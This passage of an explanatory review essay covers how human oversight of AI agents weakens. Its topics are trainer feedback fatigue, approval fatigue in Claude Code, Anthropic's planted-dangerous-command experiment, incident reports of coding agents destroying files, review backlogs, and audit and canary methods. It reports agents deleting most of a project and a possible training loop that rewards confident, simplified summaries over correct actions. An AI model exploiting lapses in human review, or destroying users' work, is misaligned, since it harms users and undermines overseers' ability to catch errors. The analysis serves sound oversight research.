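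That makes distraction a plausible explanation for the lower score, but the lower score could itself be due to chance. In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they were trying to relieve the agent's uncertainty. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, so this one could also be due to chance.

If distraction was the cause, the graph did harm because it led trainers to give random labels instead of staying silent. This agent learned from those labels, whereas it would have ignored silence. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that asking for more feedback helps only if people don't feel forced to judge moves they have no opinion on. They also cite the management saying "you get what you measure", because people who saw the agent's uncertainty reduced it and those who saw its performance seemed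 to improve it.

### Asking instead of waiting

An agent can also ask for feedback directly. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a virtual-reality experiment that compared prompted and voluntary feedback. In it, 44 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from those around it. For 21 of them, a feedback prompt appeared after every third crate the robot took to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the prompt themselves whenever they wanted.

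People who got prompts gave an average of 9.2 ratings, compared with 5.2 from people who volunteered them. The researchers found no clear difference in mental load or in time spent per rating, so the extra ratings seem to have added little burden. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. That works out to roughly 0.6 negative ratings per person with prompts and 1.1 without. The prompts brought in more feedback but only about half as much criticism, the kind of feedback a nearly competent agent most needs.

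The volunteered ratings were also a much better match than the prompted ones for how safe people later said they had felt. Someone who opens the window because the robot has just come too close is reporting a particular event, whereas a prompt may arrive when nothing has gone wrong. In this experiment the prompt arrived just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs-up. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged one, because the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was always "sufficient" in a sense.

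A weakness of volunteered feedback is that some people may give none. The researchers left another four people out of the analysis for this reason, although prompts are meant to prevent such silence. The robot also followed a fixed navigation program, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of rating would have trained it better.

### Choosing when to ask

Better-timed prompts might combine the reliability of prompting with the relevance of volunteered feedback. A common method is to train several copies of the agent's policy and ask for help when their choices differ by more than a fixed amount. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, point out that such an agent can keep asking about situations it has already mastered, and can fail to ask when the copies agree on a mistake. In one of their driving simulations, the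 car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to take over, but the agent's measured uncertainty did not indicate that it needed help.

Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, is for agents that learn from demonstrations, in which an expert takes over and shows the right action. AIM trains a function to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ clearly from what the expert would do. The agent asks for help when the function's value is above a threshold. As the agent comes to act more like the expert, the values fall and it asks less often. They report a 40% improvement over an uncertainty-based method in both the expert's effort and the speed of learning, but they did not test AIM with real people.

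AIM is designed to ask the expert for help less often as the agent improves, which saves the expert's time. It first needs a period in which the expert watches everything and steps in when they see fit, because those interventions teach it when to ask. If the expert misses a kind of error during that period, the agent may never learn to ask about it.

The agent in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks for feedback only when its learning has stalled or got worse. In simulation, it did about as well as an agent that asked at every step, with about half the feedback. But it also had a coded reward from the task. An agent that learns only from a person would find it harder to tell that its progress had stopped, because less praise could mean either that it is doing worse or that its trainer has lost interest.

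An agent can also choose its questions more carefully. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learns from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. It asks about features of the task that it knows it doesn't understand, such as how much it matters to stay away from a laptop while carrying coffee. It can also tell the person why it is asking, which is a more honest way to get their attention than making a mistake on purpose. With only a few questions, the robot did up to 30.8% better in simulation than one that chose its questions in the standard way.

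In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people chose which behaviours to compare, with suggestions from the program that they followed about two-thirds of the time. In seven of ten sessions, this method produced a better policy than ordinary pairwise comparison after the same 21 minutes of feedback. The evidence is weak, because a result at least that favourable would occur about 17% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

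The best evidence from real people concerns requests for help during a task, when the robot is no longer learning. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts whenever the robot got stuck or stopped making progress for a fixed time, and one with alerts from a learned policy.

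Jiang and colleagues had trained that policy on simulated missions. It learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would improve the result, and it mostly sent alerts when the robot was likely to do poorly alone and help was likely to make a large difference. In the trial it sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule, and 63% of them led to successful help, compared with 47%. Multiplying these averages gives about 4 fruitless alerts per session instead of 9, and between 6 and 8 useful ones in either case.

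The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 569 with no alerts. People also reported the lowest workload with the learned alerts and the highest with none, so a well-timed interruption can be less tiring than keeping watch. Too many requests can also tire people, and Jiang and colleagues warn of this alert fatigue. It may also affect people who have to approve the actions of deployed AI agents.

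These failures were unusually easy for the robot to detect, because a stuck robot stops covering new ground. A virtual dog that takes a detour to the yellow square still arrives, so its own progress would give it no reason to check for a better route.

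## Whether people check capable AI agents less

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Many of them stop before a potentially harmful action and ask the user to approve or reject it. Like praise, an approval is a positive judgement of an action, but the user gives it beforehand to let the action go ahead, rather than afterwards to make the agent do it more often. The agent may learn nothing from an approval.

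A drop in approvals is therefore different from a drop in feedback. An agent can carry on when its trainer stops giving feedback, but an agent that has asked for permission waits for an answer. Users who want to check less have to approve without reading or switch the prompts off. Approving without reading removes the checking but leaves the number of approvals the same. Switching the prompts off reduces approvals to zero, although users may still watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong.

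The main risk with a deployed agent is also different, namely that a harmful action goes ahead because the user has stopped paying attention. The model behind the agent normally stays the same during a session, so the user's inattention won't make it unlearn anything.

### When approvals become training data

An approval, rating or correction can still teach an agent if someone later trains the agent on it. A correction that a user types during a task works immediately because the agent reads it in the conversation, but it affects later sessions only if someone saves it or uses it for training. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that some Claude Code users have agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, but it doesn't say whether approvals count as a training signal.

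Other programs learn directly from users' decisions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe Hedwig, which uses a developer's decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for input, and another system that predicts people's choices about data access from their earlier ones. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as preferences, because people may approve out of habit or haste.

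Developers can also use people's rejections to build automated checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic tuned and tested it partly on 52 real actions that an employee had rejected during a session or someone had flagged afterwards. If people stop rejecting bad actions, developers will have fewer such examples.

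### More automatic approval and more interruption

The best data on how checking changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic analysed whole Claude Code sessions and individual actions that agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. The researchers couldn't read the records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

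Users with fewer than 50 sessions had Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Experienced users let more actions through without checking them first, which could mean that oversight is weakening. The API data seem to fit this interpretation. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

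Anthropic favors another explanation, that oversight is moving from approving each step to intervening when needed. New users can reject a bad action when asked to approve it, so they rarely have to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when it goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions therefore don't necessarily mean that people are neglecting oversight, since there may be fewer mistakes to correct.

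More interruptions don't always mean more oversight. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely people watch. And because Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, some of the shift to automatic approval may just reflect users finding the setting they wanted.

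It's also unclear whether the extra interruptions make up for the rejections that automatic approval removes. Suppose users who approve by hand reject 3% of actions, the rate Anthropic later reported for permission prompts, and that each decision is independent. They would reject something in about 6% of turns with two prompts and about 26% of turns with ten. Moving a fifth of all sessions to automatic approval would remove rejections from about 1.2% of all turns if each had two prompts, or 5.3% if each had ten. A rise of 4 percentage points in interruptions would make up for the smaller loss but not the larger one.

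The heavy users who reached 750 sessions may also have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results in mid-February, so reaching 750 took about five sessions a day. As with Cobot's trainers, an average can change because casual users leave, even if nobody changes their habits.

The two readings differ on what share of the agent's errors users catch, and neither approvals nor interruptions measure that. The interruptions are good evidence that many experienced users are still watching, but not that watching works as well as approving each step, or that approving each step worked well to begin with.

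### Approving without reading

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because if 97% of requests are safe, an ideal reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to object, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

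Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it included a planted error. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

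Even if testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have missed about five in six dangerous commands, so growing tired during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts. They also had none of their own files at risk, and people are presumably more careful on their own computers. Anthropic published the result while arguing that its classifier should replace manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

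The drop from 17% to 5% may have causes other than fatigue. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen dozens of harmless requests and could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. The low-prevalence effect would also lead people to miss a danger that appears once in a session.

The experiment also suggests that a program could learn little from these approvals. Suppose people approve 97% of safe actions and, like the testers, 83% of dangerous ones early in a session and 95% after 50 prompts. An early approval then multiplies the odds that an action is safe by 0.97/0.83, or about 1.17. A later one multiplies them by only 1.02, so it provides almost no information. A rejection is more informative, but it too becomes less so, multiplying the odds of danger by about 5.7 early on and about 1.7 later.

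### Damage reports and surveys

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens when agents' bad actions go through. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Users had filed 205 of these as issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. Harm was confirmed in 158 of the reports, and the other 132 demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's work.

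Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the request. Some reports belong to both groups, so problems with user review contributed to 105 in total. Failures of the software around the model contributed to 218, and the model's own mistakes to 168. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

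These reports show that automatic approval has contributed to real damage, and how. They can't show how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 reports are about 28% of the total. In Anthropic's data, users approved everything automatically in 20% to over 40% of sessions, depending on their experience, so 28% is roughly what we might see if automatic approval made no difference to the risk. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 different tools and people probably report spectacular losses more often than small ones, but it shows why we can't tell from the count alone whether automatic approval is more dangerous.

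Paying closer attention wouldn't solve the problem of uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains, so even a rested and careful user could approve a script that deletes their files.

The study by Salerno and colleagues is the best source on the reasons people give for checking less. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

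The interviews suggest that people check agents less for several reasons. One person stopped caring about permission requests after seeing many similar ones, and also said there were too many to go through. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they had the agent generate the code, tested it and shipped it without reading it.

Many respondents seemed to choose where to focus their attention. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. That fits Anthropic's view that people shift towards intervening when needed, although 40% also said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring.

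Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. They also relied on self-reports collected at a single point in time, and someone who approves requests absent-mindedly is unlikely to notice it. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with testers who missed most of the dangerous commands, although the two groups were different people doing different work.

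### The argument that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and deploy agents damages the human oversight it relies on. Their paper takes a position and reviews other people's research, with no new data. The argument has five premises:

- People must supervise agents while they run, because testing beforehand and checking the output afterwards miss too many errors.
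- This supervision demands more attention than people can sustain.
- Extended use of AI erodes the skills that supervision requires.
- Current products and workplaces encourage quick approval.
- Developers may train agents on the resulting approvals, which would make poor oversight reinforce itself.

Whether someone must supervise an agent while it runs depends largely on whether anyone can undo the damage. No one can undo a password leak, for example, and 40% of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible involved a permanent loss. For code that goes through tests and review before release, checking the result may be enough. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check, so the premise that people check capable agents less may be stronger in fields such as medicine or law.

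The claim about attention is well supported when supervision means approving every step. The tester experiment and the older research on vigilance both suggest that people do this badly. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of supervision, such as reviewing a plan or watching for trouble.

The claim about skills is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they have to take over. For AI, they cite self-reports and a study that found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is a different task from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone spots errors. To show that "oversight degrades the overseer", as they put it, researchers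 would have to test how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of supervising them, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test.

People have reasons to approve an agent's requests quickly. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved requests without much thought because they had a deadline, and one said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Some designs are meant to make people look, such as Claude Code's old default of asking before each action, but the large number of prompts may have made them look less.

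Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility that depends on what tired people still respond to. If they approve every request, a program has no differences in their decisions to learn from. But if they stop checking the action and still reject requests with hesitant or complicated explanations, training on their decisions would favour confident, simple summaries whether or not the action was right. The paper cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which makes this plausible, but it gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee because of users' approvals.

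Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That is a good reason to think adaptation will be harder, but it doesn't show that people aren't adapting. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more, may be adapting in this way.

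### Code review when output rises

People check coding agents through code review as well as permission prompts. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year.

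By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Their number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
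| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. Combining these shares with the growth in volume, we estimate that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests and commented on roughly 1.7 times as many, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 to 61 lines. Unlike trainers who lose interest once an agent performs well, these reviewers did more checking than before, but the amount of work grew faster.

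The company's records don't clearly show whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests merged and the share later reversed both stayed roughly level, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, and reversals don't capture every defect.

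Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with traceable AI use than of the rest, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very prolific contributors. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI. Some of those may have involved AI that left no trace, but reviewers may also have had less time for everything.

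*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people, although developers merged the agents' work faster. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which code that people wrote with AI received fewer comments. More comments could mean that people checked the code more closely, or that it had more problems.

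Using AI for reviews may not make the volume manageable. *Level Up!* (2026), a survey of developers with follow-up interviews, found no support for the idea that it removes the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review, so the correlation between using AI reviewers and struggling to keep up can't show whether the tools help.

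### Which cause is at work

People might check a capable agent less because it rarely errs, it asks too often, they are short of time, or they have used it for months. In ordinary use, these factors tend to change together. The table shows what each source tracked and what else could explain its result.

| Evidence | What it tracked | What else could account for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's usage data | Automatic approval and interruptions as users gain experience | Harder tasks, default settings, casual users leaving |
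| Anthropic's tester experiment | Missed dangers as prompts accumulate | Time on the task, growing evidence that the agent is safe |
| Zhong and colleagues | Causes of reported damage | Which failures people choose to report |
| Salerno and colleagues | People's own reasons for checking less | Faulty memory, several causes acting at once |
| He and colleagues | Human review as output grows | Better models, AI reviewers, the company's target |

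None of these studies separates the effect of the agent's competence from those of the number of prompts, time pressure and the user's experience. In their analysis of developers' output, He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. They failed because a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases.

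The tester experiment comes closest to testing this, because it planted the same kind of error at different points in a session. But Anthropic doesn't report varying how reliable the agent seemed beforehand. A tester who had approved 50 safe commands was more tired of prompts than one who had approved five, but also knew more about the agent, so the reported results don't separate the two effects.

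Permission prompts should make these causes easier to separate than in the training studies, because an experimenter can change how often an agent asks for approval without changing what it does. Two groups could watch the same recorded session, with one asked to approve every command and the other every tenth. Each group could also be split in half in three separate ways: by whether people first see the agent make several obvious mistakes, whether they work to a deadline, and whether they are experienced users. Everyone would then be asked to approve the same dangerous command.

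If one of these factors changed the catch rate as much as the drop from 17% to 5%, a comparison with about 100 people on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Each participant would count towards all four comparisons, so an experiment as large as Anthropic's would have more than enough people.

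## Designing oversight for limited attention and rare errors

Whatever makes people check an agent less, someone still has to decide which of its actions deserve a check. The benefit of one check is roughly

p × d × H

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer notices, and H is the harm this prevents. The check is worth making if the benefit exceeds its cost.

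Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of mistakes, and each mistake takes 10 minutes to repair. If the agent errs on one action in 20, a check saves 24 seconds of repair on average, so a 15-second check is worth doing. If the agent improves to one error in 1,000, the same check saves about half a second, and it is sensible to stop checking as long as errors still take only 10 minutes to repair. But an agent may improve mainly by making fewer small mistakes. If the average remaining error destroys 20 hours of work, each check saves nearly a minute, so the reviewer should keep checking.

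The reviewer's alertness, d, is also hard to observe, since approval rates can be high whether or not anyone is reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. These signs can conflict. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 30.5% of it at first and 36.6% later, which might suggest waning attention, but their reviews also took longer, possibly just because the code sat in a queue.

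### When more review makes things worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a model in which sending more actions to a reviewer to catch more errors can backfire. A coding agent proposes actions, and a program called a guard scores the risk of each one from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person, so a lower threshold means more reviews.

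Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation used 125 actions that Turan had chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan had labelled them by hand, 83 as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or the reviewer misses it.

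| Reviews before fatigue starts, C | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The benefit comes from saving the reviewer's attention for dangerous actions. With C = 25, 80 reviews (64% of the actions) are worth about 52 reviews by someone who never tires, and 125 reviews are worth about 61. If the guard picked 80 actions that were all dangerous, the reviewer would catch about 52 of them. If the reviewer went through all 125 in random order and two thirds were dangerous, they would catch only about 40.

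If the guard picked the 80 actions at random, the reviewer would catch only about 34, fewer than by reviewing everything. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangers, so each extra review adds something. Reviewing less therefore helps only if the guard can tell which actions to leave out. Turan attributes the result to the assumed fatigue, but it also depends on the quality of the guard.

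Turan did not test the model on people, and says that a human study should come next. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks far too generous, since Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The model may also assume that reviewers tire too quickly. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite an airport study by Meuter and Lacherez in which baggage screeners with a heavy workload detected 94% of test threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At more than 5.4 images a minute, they had looked at over 160 bags by then. Turan's reviewer with C = 25 would have dropped to 20% before the 70th. Inspecting bags is very different from inspecting computer commands, so the airport figures don't replace Turan's, but they show that the point at which extra reviews start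 to do harm is quite uncertain.

### How many checks find a rare error

Instead of asking someone to review everything, an organisation could have them check a random sample carefully. If a fraction e of actions are wrong, and errors occur independently, the probability that n random checks include at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If one action in 1,000 is an error, a reviewer would need to check 2,995 randomly chosen actions for a 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample of that size would include three errors on average. At 30 seconds per action, the review would take about 25 hours.

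The reviewer also has to notice the error. If they notice a fraction d of the errors in the work they review, e becomes e × d in the formula.

| Share of errors the reviewer spots | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2,995 |
| 50% | about 5,990 |
| 17% | about 17,600 |
| 5% | about 59,900 |

The last two rows use the rates at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands early and late in a session. A careless audit of 3,000 actions could easily find no errors even if the agent errs as often as before.

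If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 3,000 random checks, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. If the reviewer spots only half the errors, the limit doubles to about one in 500. These limits assume that errors are independent, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the same mistake 50 times in one session and never elsewhere. When errors cluster like this, checking 3,000 actions from different sessions is more informative than checking 3,000 from a few.

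Random audits measure how often an agent errs, but they prevent little harm. A reviewer who checks 3,000 of 100,000 actions will miss about 97% of the errors, and finding a mistaken deletion later doesn't undo it. Random audits are also nearly useless for very rare disasters. If an error occurs once in 100,000 actions, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

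### Checking by stakes

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible and the rest are ordinary, and it gets 1 in 1,000 of each kind wrong. An ordinary error loses an hour of work, and an irreversible one loses 1,000 hours. The expected loss is about 10 hours from ordinary actions and 100 hours from irreversible ones, so 1% of the actions account for about 90% of the expected harm.

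A reviewer who has time for 300 checks and spots half the errors would save under 2 hours on average by choosing actions at random. If they instead check all 100 irreversible actions and 200 of the others, they would save about 50 hours. The 200 checks of ordinary actions add almost nothing to this saving, but they can reveal errors in actions that nobody thought were risky. Because the reviewer checks only about one in 50 ordinary actions, each error found among them counts as about 50 in an estimate of the overall error rate.

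The stakes are difficult to quantify. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 to allowing one that needed approval, and 1 to interrupting someone over a safe action. With a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything for review. Turan chose the penalties rather than measuring them, and acknowledges that less extreme ones would change the policy.

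People may not agree on which actions are risky. Turan instructed three language models to act as reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their ratings agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

### Fewer prompts, with more in them

The same reasoning suggests that agents should ask for approval only before irreversible or other serious actions. The user then has fewer prompts to read, and a larger share of them should be refused. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent asks about only 20 of them, including the dangerous one, the share of dangerous requests rises from 0.1% to 5%, which should also reduce the misses caused by rarity. Zhong and colleagues point out that some users turn approval off to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

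Anthropic's tester experiment gives a rough idea of how well a guard must choose which actions to show the user. If the rejection rate fell from 17% to 5% because the number of prompts grew, a person who saw all 1,000 requests would catch a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. A guard that kept the number of prompts small would do better if it flagged at least about 30% of the dangerous actions. But the user would still approve about five in six of the dangerous actions it flagged, so cutting the number of prompts is not enough.

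The content of the prompts may matter as much, because a bare command often doesn't show what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent offer several options for consequential steps, instead of one to accept or reject. For work that can be undone, they suggest that the agent finish a logical unit and then show all the changes together.

The main objection to selective prompts is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. An agent might read a password, write it to a file and then publish the file. A rule that checks each step separately might allow all three. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a prompt that links the proposed action to the agent's earlier ones and states their combined consequence. The experiment compared four versions of the prompt, including one that listed the same facts in chronological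 order. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each. With 20 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's alertness by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or get more training. If the reviewer approves a planted error, the system must not carry it out.

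A useful estimate of a reviewer's detection rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Narrowing that to within about 10 percentage points either way takes around 60 planted errors, or roughly three months at one per working day. Pooling results from several reviewers is quicker, but it doesn't show whether one of them has stopped looking.

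Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. In the four-month study by Buser and colleagues, about one image in 45 contained a projected threat. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report an average detection rate of 88% at another airport. Under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

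Planted errors may also improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters on a screen, and the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment with 32 people, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not detectably increase. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

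But when people had to look for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials, and that they didn't inspect more of the display. A reviewer who regularly sees planted file deletions may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords. The first experiment also planted far more targets than an office could tolerate in an agent's real work, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

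Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected threats. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who spots the artefact scores a hit without finding the threat in the ordinary way, so the detection rate may be too high. Reviewers could recognise planted commands in the same way if the commands don't fit the task the agent is doing.

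Someone also has to maintain the tests and act on the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, had incomplete data from projected threats for every year from 2009 to 2014 and had not analysed the data it did have at the national level. TSA also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. It concluded that one covert testing programme had probably overstated how well screeners did, and hired a contractor to validate the tests independently. According to HSToday, a later GAO review found that the tests had improved but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

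Mitchell and colleagues also object that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge people's performance. They add that planted errors are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

Even so, planted errors provide an estimate of the reviewer's detection rate, which random audits alone do not. If a reviewer finds no real errors in 3,000 random checks and catches 8 of 10 planted ones, our best estimate of the upper limit on the error rate is one in 800. If we instead use the low end of the plausible range for the detection rate, the limit rises to about one in 440.

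### Rotation and breaks

Another response to fatigue is to rotate reviewers before they tire. European regulations limit continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners rest for 10 minutes or do another task. Buser and colleagues say the limit seems to come from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening.

Their field study at an international airport compared 22 screeners who worked for up to an hour at a time with 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Average detection rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. In the group with longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute, which applied to about 15% of the images. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* likewise found no difference in a one-hour simulation between security officers who took a 10-minute break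 every 20 minutes and those who took none.

These results suggest that limiting the number of decisions per minute may matter more than limiting the length of a shift. Choosing and training reviewers may matter more still, because differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as workload, time on the task and the other measured factors combined. The results don't show that people can review safely for an hour. Screeners in the field study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The screeners also got faster over time and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

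Rotation is harder when reviewers are supervising an agent. A screener can judge a bag without having seen the previous one, but a new reviewer may need to learn what the agent has been asked to do and what it has already changed. Changing reviewers between tasks avoids most of this catching up, but a single task may last for hours.

### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A programmer who still writes code should be better at recognising bad code, and the organisation keeps people who understand the work well enough to supervise it.

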